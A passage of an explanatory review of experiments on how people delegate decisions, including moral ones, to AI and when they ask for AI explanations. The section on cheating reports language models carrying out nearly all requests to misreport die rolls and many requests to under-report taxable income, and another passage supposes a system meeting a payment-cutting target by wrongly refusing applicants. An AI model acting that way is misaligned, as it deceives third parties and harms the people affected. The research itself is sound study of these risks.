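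The quiz teams beat even a perfect choice between their AIs, while Fügener's delegators could not beat a single AI. This is most likely because the quiz teams saw the answers first. A player may recognise a name she could not recall, whereas someone delegating in advance has to predict her own failure. The question writers also looked for questions on which humans and AI would have different weaknesses, which made combining the two more useful than usual.

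Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and that wrong AI answers misled them 1.5% of the time. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer and the other had the right answer, teams missed 60.7% of their opportunities to adopt the right one. A council that bought a second system as a check might get little from it if the officer follows whichever one agrees with him.

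Teams improved with practice. When their AIs disagreed, they picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75% by the end. But they had advantages that few workplaces offer, including being told immediately whether each answer was right.

### Choosing between two AI agents

Handing a decision to an AI agent also means telling it what one wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared two ways of doing this. Their 267 participants chose between pairs of lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, received only a participant's choices, and another received only the instructions. Participants then made 13 new choices themselves. No choice between lotteries is right for everyone, so the right answer for each agent was what the participant chose in this second set.

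The agent that learned from choices matched 74% of the new decisions, the agent that followed instructions matched 71%, and an agent that knew nothing about the participant matched 65%. Learning from as few as two well-selected past choices worked as well as following the written instructions. The instructions did worse because of what participants put in them. When Claude wrote the instructions instead, after looking at a participant's 13 choices, the match rate rose to 73%.

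Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that served them better, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Since 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, the poor choices came mostly from wrong expectations rather than carelessness.

This result is weaker than it sounds. With 13 decisions, a single match changes an agent's score by almost eight percentage points, so luck often determined which agent scored better for a given person. That would push the share of good picks towards 50% even if people had some insight. The agents also differed by less than half a decision out of 13 on average, so picking the wrong one usually made little difference.

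Other evidence suggests that people are wary of agents that learn from their behaviour. According to TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, most participants in another lottery experiment were happy to delegate to an algorithm that maximised the average payout, but noticeably fewer would delegate to one that tried to infer what they would have chosen. After a lottery paid nothing, people were more likely to drop the inferring algorithm but not the maximising one, even though the lottery may have been a good choice.

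### Differences between tasks and between people

People adjust how much they rely on an AI to suit the task. Biswas's participants delegated less on grammar, where the AI was worst, than on travel or pictures. The quiz teams muted their AIs up to 30% more on topics that were difficult for AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them unmuted for literature and military history. Jung and Seiter (2021), in Irlenbusch's account, found that time pressure made people less sure of their own forecasts and more willing to use an algorithm's.

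None of these tasks involved much money. Fügener's participants earned about $4.45 for an hour's work, and the quiz players competed for a total of $600 in gift cards. Bartling and colleagues found that people pay more to keep control when the stakes are higher, so small-stakes experiments may understate how reluctant people are to delegate decisions that matter to them. In experiments where a decision affects somebody else, people also object to machines on moral grounds.

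The age of the AI systems matters too. Fügener used a 2016 image classifier that was only five points better than people, and many of the quiz agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. A person who keeps the right cases can add a lot to an AI that is right 77% of the time. If the AI is right 98% of the time, she can add at most two points, and can easily lose more by keeping the wrong cases. With an AI that accurate, people who are bad at judging what they know have a reason to hand over the whole task, except where they know something the AI does not, such as whose money is in the applicant's account.

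Self-confidence generally makes people keep decisions for themselves, but it is a poor guide to who uses AI well. In Biswas's study, confidence predicted whether participants delegated once they had started a task, but not before the first round. Among the quiz teams, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. Teams of middling ability struck the best balance between relying on AI too much and too little.

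General trust in automation has a clearer effect. Biswas and colleagues found that participants' initial estimates of the AI's accuracy were about eight points higher for each extra point on a five-point trust scale, and that more trusting participants delegated more. Participants who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic about it. But neither AI literacy nor "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, had a reliable effect on how much participants delegated. Training staff to understand AI might therefore change their expectations of it without affecting how much they delegate.

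Some people habitually leave decisions to others. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured this "buck-passing" tendency in 810 participants, who then judged whether statements about food were facts or myths. Those who scored higher sought out and relied on AI suggestions more, and spent less time reading the AI's explanations. People inclined to gather information thoroughly before deciding spent longer on the explanations.

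These correlations do not show why buck-passers turn to AI. They may just dislike making decisions, since shifting responsibility seems an unlikely motive in a food quiz where a wrong answer hurts nobody. If the same pattern holds at work and a council lets officers choose when to consult the system, its heaviest users will be the officers who read its reasons least.

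## Experiments on delegating moral and social decisions

Some decisions, such as which of two charities gets a donation or which employees lose their jobs, have no correct answer that an experimenter could check. They require weighing some people's interests against others', so people cannot decide whether to delegate them on accuracy alone. Researchers have studied whether people think a machine should be allowed to make such decisions, whether they delegate when the decision is theirs, and how delegating changes the way they treat others.

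### What people think as observers

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies with online participants in the United States and Canada. In most of them, participants read about a life-changing decision that a human or a machine would make or had made, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide.

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
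|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike, averaged over good and bad outcomes | 3.53 | 1.90 |

Participants preferred the human even when the machine's decision turned out well, so their preference did not come only from expecting machines to decide badly. Bigman and Gray think it arose partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. Participants rated the parole computer's ability to think and plan at 2.73 out of 5, but its ability to feel at only 1.20. In several of the studies, such ratings statistically accounted for much of the preference for the human. But when the researchers gave a medical computer an expressive voice and a script about its emotions, participants did not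 find it significantly more acceptable.

Keeping a human in charge helped more. When 100 participants chose who should decide about the surgery, 4 picked the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice.

A better success rate also made the computer more acceptable, but only when participants compared it directly with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. The other 28% chose the doctor despite the lower success rate, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Other participants rated just one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. They found a computer with a 95% success rate no more acceptable than one with 75%. People may therefore object to a machine in principle and still choose it once they see how much refusing it would lower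 the patient's chances.

None of these participants had to make the decision themselves, and their answers had no consequences for anybody.

### When the decision is one's own

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, let participants decide where a real donation would go. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net. Participants could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give vitamin A to seven children. Both charities prevent deaths among young children. The choice did not affect participants' own pay, and the researchers carried out the choices of one participant in ten.

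Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant, whose own choice would then count. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. Participants were not told how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of people who had decided for themselves, so it would tend to choose much as another participant would.

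| Experiment | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe | 17.0% | 6.75% |
| Study 2: 4,843 people in Germany and the US | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Study 2, real donation only | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Study 2, hypothetical donation only | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| Follow-up: 592 people in the US | 18.6% | 11.0% |

Most people kept the decision, but those who could delegate to an AI gave it up more often than those who could delegate to another participant. This preference did not differ significantly by country, age, gender or ethnicity. It was also no stronger when participants had to choose which of two donations to destroy instead of which to make. The preference did not come from wanting to spare the other participant a burden. In the follow-up, some participants read that the other person had already chosen and would have nothing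 more to do. Of these, 11.6% delegated, almost the same share as among those who were not told this.

People delegated more when they found the choice hard. In study 2, 16.8% of those who rated it "very easy" delegated, compared with 41.0% of those who rated it "very difficult". In study 1, the figures were 9.8% and 23.7%. Participants rated the difficulty after deciding, so these figures do not prove that difficulty caused delegation, but they make it unlikely that people delegated mainly out of indifference.

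These results can be reconciled with Bigman and Gray's. Bigman and Gray compared a machine with a doctor, an officer or a panel of experts, while Hüholt and Szech compared an AI with a stranger who had no special knowledge. Someone could consistently prefer a doctor to a machine and a machine to a stranger. More than 70% of Hüholt and Szech's participants decided for themselves when they could have used the AI, which fits a general wish to have humans make moral decisions. The experiments also took place years apart, before and after chatbots became familiar.

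Participants delegated about as often when the donation was real (22.8%) as when it was hypothetical (23.3%). Hüholt and Szech had expected more delegation when it was real, because the responsibility would weigh more heavily. Delegation to the AI did rise by 3.8 percentage points, but delegation to another participant fell by 4.7 points, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that people feel a duty not to pass a moral choice to another human ("if a human decides, it should be me"), but see an AI as a different way of deciding.

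Delegation to AI fell from 29.7% to 25.9%, or by about an eighth, when the decision was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech also state that it was 40% less likely, but that figure compares the change for AI with the opposite change for humans.

### Whether people talk themselves into trusting the AI

Hüholt and Szech propose that people overrate the AI's ability so that they can pass on a hard decision without feeling that they are dodging it. People can't easily argue that a random stranger has better moral judgement than they do, but few know how well an AI would choose, so they can believe whatever suits them. This would be a form of moral wiggle room, in which people use their uncertainty about the delegate as an excuse.

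The main evidence is how participants, after deciding, rated an AI's ability to choose between donations and make moral decisions in general. On a five-point scale, participants who could delegate to an AI gave it an average of 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a human gave AI an average of 2.47 in both cases. Because participants were randomly assigned to these groups, prior admiration for AI cannot account for the difference.

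The difference is small, however, and every group's average was below the midpoint of 3. The study estimates that people who delegated to the AI rated it at about 3.5, compared with 2.4 among those who turned it down.

The higher ratings could have other explanations. After delegating, people may overrate the AI to feel better about their choice, in which case the inflated belief did not lead them to delegate. Or they may assume that researchers who let an AI direct real money have good grounds for trusting it, which would not be self-deception. But trust in the researchers does not easily explain why, when the donation was real, participants who could delegate to the AI also rated it as slightly more capable of feeling, at 1.83 instead of 1.70.

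In study 1, 13 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who delegated to another participant. That is about 3% of the 400 people in each group. But 30 people wrote that the AI would make a better decision, while only one wrote this about the other participant. So more people delegated to the AI mainly because they believed, or had persuaded themselves, that it would choose better. It is impossible to tell which from their answers, since people who deceive themselves would give the same reason as people who are sincere.

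Ratings of responsibility have a similar weakness. In study 2, participants rated how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt and whether they had a moral duty to decide.

| Average responsibility rating (1 to 5) | Kept the decision | Delegated it |
|---|---|---|
| Could delegate to an AI | 4.13 | 3.13 |
| Could delegate to another participant | 3.97 | 3.21 |

Hüholt and Szech emphasise that the gap between the columns is larger for the AI. But about two-thirds of the extra gap comes from the especially high responsibility ratings of people who turned the AI down. Those who delegated gave similar ratings whichever delegate they used. It is also unclear whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who wanted less responsibility were the ones who delegated.

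These experiments give strong evidence that people prefer an AI to a stranger when they delegate a moral choice, and weaker evidence that they do so because they deceive themselves. Researchers could test self-deception more directly by having people rate the AI before they learn that they can delegate to it. They could also show people the AI's record, which would leave less room for wishful thinking.

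### Asking a machine to cheat

For Hüholt and Szech's participants, the only benefit of delegating was relief from a choice. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who could profit if a machine misreported results for them. In most of its 13 experiments, participants watched die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Over ten rolls, honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

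Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| Who reports, and how the participant instructs the machine | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reports the rolls | 95% |
| The machine reports, following a rule the participant sets for each roll | about 75% |
| The machine reports, after learning from example data the participant picks | about 50% |
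| The machine reports, following a dial the participant sets between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this pattern to deniability. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" knows that she is ordering a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine without thinking about it. The results were nearly the same among 597 people who had to delegate and 801 who could choose. About half of those with a choice delegated, regardless of how they had to instruct the machine, so vague instructions led to more cheating without making people more likely to delegate.

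The figure for the dial needs careful interpretation because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People who picked a setting at random would have appeared honest just 14% of the time. But the main results held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the real rolls, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. Around a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. But humans and machines differed in how they responded to these requests. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

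A tax task tested whether this was also true of more realistic cheating. Participants earned money and reported their income, and a 35% tax on the reported amount went to the Red Cross. The language models carried out about 60% of the requests to report no income. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of full cheating requests across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. In the tax task, people did ask for slightly more dishonesty from machines. On average, they wanted machines to report 82.9% of the income and human agents to report 85.0%.

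Adding a warning to the models' instructions reduced cheating but usually did not end it. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still cheated most of the time after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's message. This remedy is awkward because a deployer would have to foresee each kind of cheating and ban it explicitly.

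All four models are now old, so newer ones may refuse more often. The results for rules, examples and dials do not depend on the models, because simple programs did the reporting in those experiments. These results also apply to more than dice. The council manager would probably never write a rule to refuse applicants who are looking after a relative's money, but she might set the system a target for reducing payments, which it could meet by refusing those people.

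After trying the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues therefore recommend that people always have the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default.

### Sharing money and laying people off

People can also use an AI to distance themselves from a decision they made on their own. In an experiment in Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment much longer, and they gave the recipient significantly less.

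The people who chose to use ChatGPT were more often prosocial ones, who would normally give more, so self-selection probably does not explain why they gave less. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that ChatGPT made keeping the money feel less wrong. Participants in a control group could instead use an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, which helped separate the effect of involving an apparently responsible agent from the effect of distance from the decision. Participants who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility were more likely to use it.

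This result supports responsibility shifting more directly than the donation experiments do, because participants gave up time to involve an AI they did not need. It also suggests that people with stronger consciences may benefit most from using AI as an excuse.

In *Only a Coward hides behind AI?* (2021), Freisinger and Schneider asked people to imagine deciding on layoffs. Participants were less willing to delegate to AI when acting on someone else's behalf than when deciding for themselves. *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026), an account from Schneider's university, FHV, attributes this reluctance to a sense of responsibility towards third parties. But Hüholt and Szech report that the main reason people gave in interviews for delegating was relief from the burden of responsibility.

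Responsibility may therefore make a decision unpleasant enough that people want to pass it on, but also make passing it on seem like a failure of duty. The council officer decides on the council's behalf, so he may feel that duty more strongly than someone making a private decision. However, the layoffs were imaginary, and a manager who has to face the employees might behave differently.

People who imagined being affected by the layoffs did not generally prefer a human decision-maker. Hüholt and Szech report that they did favour one when the person in charge was acting on his own behalf. So a manager who avoids AI because he assumes employees would object may be wrong about what they want.

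### Delegates in cooperation games

Several experiments have tested whether delegating makes groups worse at cooperating, as we would expect if delegating always made people more selfish. They use a "collective-risk dilemma", in which group members pay into a shared fund to prevent a loss. If the fund reaches its target, everyone keeps whatever they did not contribute. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), a group that misses the target has a 90% chance of losing everything it has left.

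Suppose five people have £10 each and need to raise £25. If everyone gives £5, they all keep £5. Someone who gives nothing keeps £10 if the others make up the difference, but only £1 on average if the group falls short. Each person would like the others to pay, but everyone loses if too many people rely on the others.

In the later version of this research, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people delegated to artificial agents. The benefit was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants wrongly expected agents to contribute less than humans.

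Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, again found that people contributed more through agents they had set up themselves, but this time their groups did not succeed more often. Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, told VUB, his university in Brussels, that the agents were consistent but could not adapt flexibly to what others did.

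Being unable to change a decision after delegating it may explain both findings. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), delegation may raise cooperation because it works as a commitment. Someone who sets a contribution in advance cannot withdraw it when irritated with the other players, but also cannot add the last few pounds when the group is about to miss its target.

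Results from other games are less encouraging. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, has reported first results from a programme by Terrucha and Köbis that covers four games. Delegating to AI reduced cooperation in three of them:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray.
- In the Stag Hunt, cooperation pays best if both players cooperate, but it is risky to cooperate alone.
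- In the Snowdrift Game, both players benefit if somebody does a chore, and each would rather leave it to the other.

Delegating made people more generous in the fourth, the Dictator Game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. Tontrup and Sprigman found the opposite. One possible reason is that Terrucha and Köbis had participants instruct the AI by setting rules or goals, choosing training data or writing prompts. Writing a general rule for sharing may encourage people to think about what is fair, while sending a selfish offer through ChatGPT mainly puts some distance between giver and recipient. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

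In all four games, participants were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more, and less likely if making their own decisions had. Some apparently moral choices about whether to delegate may therefore reflect participants learning which option earns more.

### How onlookers assign blame

Delegating to a machine protects people from blame only if others accept it as an excuse. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl let participants delegate a logic task to either another person or an algorithm. The researchers matched the algorithm's error rate to that of the people in the room and showed participants how well their potential delegate performed. The algorithm had no name, voice or face. Hüholt and Szech report that when the outcome was bad, people who had delegated to the algorithm were punished less than those who had delegated to a person.

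Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment suggested the reverse, since dictators were punished less when they delegated to a person than to a die. But that person had chosen to be unfair, whereas someone who fails at a logic task has not wronged anyone on purpose. How much blame shifts to a human delegate may depend on whether the delegate made a selfish choice or an honest mistake.

Hüholt and Szech also describe an earlier experiment (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018) in which onlookers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a human, and they interpret this as disapproval of machines. Together with the results on punishment, the finding might instead mean that people who delegate to machines get less credit as well as less blame. A claims officer who relied on a system would then have less at stake in whether a decision was good or bad.

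Other studies in Hüholt and Szech's review complicate this. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) found no significant difference in how responsible people felt when sharing a decision with a machine rather than a person. Awad and colleagues (2020) and Shank and colleagues (2019) found that people blame an AI less than a human for the same wrong. If onlookers excuse the person who delegated and also blame the machine less, nobody may be held responsible for some harms.

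Dong and Bocian (2024) found that participants assigned more responsibility to an AI when they imagined making a harmful decision with it themselves than when they judged someone else who had. The council officer may therefore sincerely believe that the system was responsible for his wrongful refusal, but still hold a colleague responsible for the same mistake.

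## Experiments on when people ask for an explanation

How often people ask for an AI system's explanation varies widely between experiments. In an early study of everyday software by Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), participants wanted an explanation in about 7% of instances, according to *Quantifying the Demand for Explainability* (Weber, Hußmann and Eiband, 2021). In the experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants decided on real loans with an AI's help. About 45% of those who could see its explanation chose to, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. In two experiments on self-driving cars by Hüholt, between 85% and 88% of participants looked at the explanation.

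| Study | Setting | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunt and colleagues | Everyday software | Instances in which a user wanted an explanation | about 7% |
| Chan | Real loans, with an AI's risk rating | People who chose to see the explanation | about 45% |
| Hüholt | One imaginary accident | People who clicked to see the explanation | 85–88% |

Part of the gap arises because Bunt and colleagues counted occasions, while Chan and Hüholt counted people. Someone who wonders about a new feature once and ignores it the next 13 times wants an explanation 7% of the time. Hüholt's experiments showed each person a single decision, so the same behaviour would have counted as 100%. People also have little reason to ask for explanations from everyday software, since a poor suggestion usually does no harm.

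Chan's and Hüholt's experiments are easier to compare. They differ mainly in what people had to give up to see an explanation and what they might find in it.

### Looking when it costs nothing

Hüholt's experiments had 393 and 492 participants from the United States. Each participant read about a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident and had to either stay on course or swerve. In the moral version, people would die either way, while in the neutral version the car would only damage property. In one moral scenario, the car could kill either a man, a girl and a female athlete who were crossing against a red light, or four elderly men and a boy who were crossing on green. In the matching neutral scenario, it could hit either a tree trunk, a branch and a traffic sign, or a concrete column and four pylons.

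Participants first said what they would do. They then saw the AI's decision and a short note on the factors it considered. They could click to read a full explanation of how each factor affected the decision and what would have changed it. In the moral example, the AI would have spared the three people crossing on red if the boy had been with them.

Clicking was free and had no effect on pay or on any later task. It took no extra time either, because everyone had to wait a minute and a half before moving on. This rules out haste as a reason to decline. The wait may also have led more people to click, since reading about the decision was probably more interesting than just waiting.

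Demand for explanations was about the same in moral and neutral cases. In study 1, 85% of participants looked in the moral version and 88% in the neutral one, and in study 2 the figures were 86% and 85%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hüholt had predicted lower demand for moral explanations in study 2, because they can threaten a person's values.

Participants felt more uncomfortable at the thought of reading the explanation in the moral version of study 2 (4.07 out of 7) than in the neutral one (2.42). Most of them still chose to read it. Hüholt points out, though, that nobody was really hurt and each person saw only one unfamiliar case, which favours curiosity over avoidance. A claims officer handling his two-hundredth recommendation of the month may be less curious.

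### Disagreement and surprise

In theory, people who want to be right should ask for an explanation more often when the AI contradicts them, and people who want to protect their own view should ask less often. Hüholt could test this because she knew what each participant would have done.

| Share who looked at the explanation | AI agreed with the participant | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, neutral | 83.9% | 91.2% |
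| Study 1, moral | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Study 2, neutral | 78.8% | 91.3% |
| Study 2, moral | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Study 1 seemed to support both predictions. After a disagreement, people were more likely to look at the explanation if only property was at stake and less likely if lives were. But participants had agreed with the AI in 71% of the moral cases and only 44% of the neutral ones, so fewer than 60 people had disagreed with it on a moral case. If that group had looked as often as people who disagreed on a neutral case, only seven or eight more people would have looked.

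In study 2, Hüholt chose the scenarios so that about half the participants in each version would disagree with the AI. The avoidance did not clearly replicate. In the moral version, people who disagreed looked at the explanation slightly more often than people who agreed, but the difference was negligible. In the moral versions of both studies combined, about 84% of people who disagreed and 87% of people who agreed looked at the explanation. These experiments therefore do not prove that people avoid explanations of moral decisions they dislike.

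The evidence is stronger for neutral cases. Disagreement raised demand for explanations in both studies, and the gap of more than 12 percentage points in study 2 was statistically significant. Hüholt treats disagreement as a general predictor of demand, but the estimate she relies on applies only to neutral cases.

She also asked participants in study 2 about their motives. Those who wanted an accurate understanding of the situation were more likely to look at the explanation. Each extra point on a seven-point scale roughly tripled the odds, enough to raise an 80% chance of looking to about 93%. People were less likely to look if they wanted to defend their own judgement. When the AI had disagreed with them, each extra point on this motive more than halved the odds, enough to lower a 90% chance to about 80%. The link was weaker when the AI had agreed, as one would expect if people were protecting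 their view, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Moral cases made people more defensive (4.93 out of 7, compared with 4.50). They may also have made people slightly more motivated to be accurate, although that difference was not significant. Hüholt thinks these motives could offset each other, which would explain why overall demand for explanations was the same.

This account is plausible, but the measures are weak. One of the three questions about defensiveness asked participants whether the possibility that their view would be challenged had influenced their decision to open the explanation. That comes close to asking people why they didn't open it and then using their answers to predict that they didn't. Similarly, people who have just opened an explanation are likely to say they wanted to understand the situation. Hüholt did not try to make some participants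 more defensive than others, so the results show which motives are associated with opening an explanation, but not which ones cause people to open it.

Curiosity predicted looking at the explanation in both studies. In the second, it no longer did once Hüholt controlled for the other motives, perhaps because being curious and wanting to be accurate are much the same in practice. People who expected the explanation to be useful also looked more, as we would expect if they were simply weighing the benefits of looking against the drawbacks.

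Surprises other than disagreement can also lead people to ask for an explanation. In an experiment in Penn State's *To explain or not?*, 227 single people in the United States answered questions on an invented dating site. They read that the site normally chose five "Top Picks" for each user. Some got five, while others got two or ten, with a note that this was unusual. Participants could then ask for more information about their results.

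People who got the five matches they expected trusted the site without needing an explanation. People who got two or ten wanted to know why, although Yuan Sun, who led the study, had thought ten would simply please people. A short explanation was enough to raise trust among people who got ten matches, but those who got two needed a more detailed one.

So people also ask for explanations when they have no complaint. S. Shyam Sundar, another of the researchers, suggests that users who got too few matches wondered whether something was wrong with them, and those who got too many wondered whether their standards were too loose. Joseph Walther, a third researcher, points out that asking another person why they behaved unexpectedly is awkward, while people seem quite willing to ask a machine.

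Penn State describes this pattern but doesn't say what share of each group asked for an explanation, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the council's officers ask mainly when a recommendation surprises them, they will rarely question familiar kinds of mistake. An officer who has seen a hundred refusals over savings will not be surprised by another, even if it is wrong because the money belongs to the applicant's mother.

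### When an explanation could cost money

Unlike Hüholt's participants, Chan's had something to lose by looking. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes how Chan's 2,512 participants, recruited online, acted as loan officers and reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000. The borrowers were unemployed and needed the money to live on. An AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could approve both loans or follow the AI and approve only one. The loans were real, and participants knew that a private lender would act on their answers if they were randomly selected.

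Some participants earned a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others earned a dollar only if the loan was repaid, according to a summary of the research in Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. Many in both groups could choose whether to see how the AI had reached its rating. Some of them first read a hint that the AI might have used demographic details, and others read one that it might have used financial details.

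About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, and 45% chose to see its explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction, which helped them earn the bonus. But they were less likely to look at the explanation, especially if they had been told that it might involve race and gender. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people with a fixed bonus.

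To test whether participants were avoiding evidence of bias or just extra reading, Chan changed what the explanation could reveal. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the public plan for the study, describes a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The gap between the two bonus groups almost disappeared in that version and also shrank when participants expected a purely financial explanation, a pattern that a dislike of reading would not produce.

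Learning from an explanation that the AI had marked borrowers down for being non-White or female made people more likely to override it and approve both loans. Altiorem puts the rise at 7.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about two-fifths. For someone whose bonus depended on repayment, overriding the AI meant backing a borrower with a 90% risk of default. Avoiding the explanation was the easiest way to keep both the bonus and a clear conscience, which is the "moral wiggle room" that Dana, Weber and Kuang described.

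This experiment is the best evidence so far that people avoid AI explanations on purpose, because it varied the motive and the content of the explanation separately. But deliberate avoidance explains only a small part of the skipping. More than half of the participants did not look at the explanation, and the bonus added only about 10 percentage points to that share. Most of those who skipped it presumably wanted to save time or did not care how the AI worked. The sums were also tiny for the participants, though not for the borrowers. A loan officer with a large commission might be more tempted to skip the explanation, or might be more careful because an employer could check.

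Chan also let other participants judge these decisions and reduce a decision-maker's bonus at almost no cost to themselves. According to Altiorem, they deducted an average of 13.3% of earnings from people who stood to gain from repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalty was 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part, so ignorance was a poor excuse to others. People who avoided this information may not have expected this, or they may mainly have wanted an excuse for themselves.

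Together with Hüholt's results, this suggests that a moral subject does not by itself make people avoid explanations. Her participants were just as willing to read about deaths as about damaged traffic signs, but they had no money at stake and no decision left to make. Chan's bonus group had money at stake and a decision to make, and the council officer is in much the same position when he has a queue to clear.

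### Undervaluing reasons when one knows more than the AI

People may also skip an explanation because they misjudge how useful it is. Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, planned a second experiment to measure how much people would pay for an explanation. Participants had to predict whether a real past borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the loan "high risk", and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants could bid for an explanation that would reveal whether the gap was the reason for the label.

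They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. Most people would assume such a gap meant the borrower had lost a job, so the new fact should have made the explanation more valuable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI's label is equally likely to come from the gap or from the borrower's debts, and a correct prediction earns $10.

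| Reason for the "high risk" label | Chance of repayment if nobody knows why there was a gap | Chance of repayment if the gap was for a course |
|---|---|---|
| The gap | 20% | 80% |
| The debts | 20% | 20% |

A person who knows nothing about the course should predict default regardless of the reason for the label. She will be right 80% of the time with or without the explanation, so it is worth nothing to her.

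A person who knows about the course can't rely on the label alone. If the label comes from the gap, the AI has probably treated a good sign as a bad one, but if it comes from the debts, the warning is still valid. Without the explanation, the chance of repayment is halfway between 80% and 20%, so any prediction has a 50% chance of being right. With it, she can predict repayment when the label comes from the gap and default when it comes from the debts, and be right 80% of the time. That gain of 30 percentage points makes the explanation worth 30% of $10, or $3.

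Without help, Chan's participants did the opposite of what this reasoning requires. After learning about the certificate, they lowered the amount they were willing to pay by an average of 25.6%. When the researcher guided them through the logic, they raised it to an average of 23.7% above their original offer.

Chan attributes this to a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that people do not work out in advance what they would do after each possible answer. Knowing why the borrower had a gap did not tell participants whether the AI had counted it against him, but they may have felt that they now knew enough about the gap. The guidance may account for some of the rise, because teaching people why explanations are valuable also reveals what the researcher expects. The rise does at least show that participants could follow the argument and were not simply uninterested.

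The council officer faces the same problem if the applicant has told him that most of the £1,900 belongs to her mother. Knowing this gives him more reason to find out whether the system recommended refusal because of the money, though he might think it means he needs no explanation. He can disregard the recommendation if the money was the reason, but he should look into any other reason, such as a missing document.

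The people who could most easily correct an AI may therefore be the ones who undervalue its reasons. Getting them to read those reasons might not be enough. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), which studied a different task, found that people who saw an AI's reasoning trusted the AI more and made less use of what only they knew.

### Reasons from one's own values

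In all these experiments, people chose whether to see the reasons for one AI's decision. Park and colleagues instead gave participants several sets of reasons and asked whose advice they would want. The answers show what kind of reasons people look for when they want an explanation.

The researchers first measured each person's values with a questionnaire, then built three AI advisers around the results. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday or stay home to prepare a work presentation. A participant might rank caring for people she is close to above personal achievement.

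| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend over the years also means not overextending oneself | 40% |
| Shares both | Go to the party | Being there shows that she cares | 31% |
| Shares her decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens her reputation | 29% |

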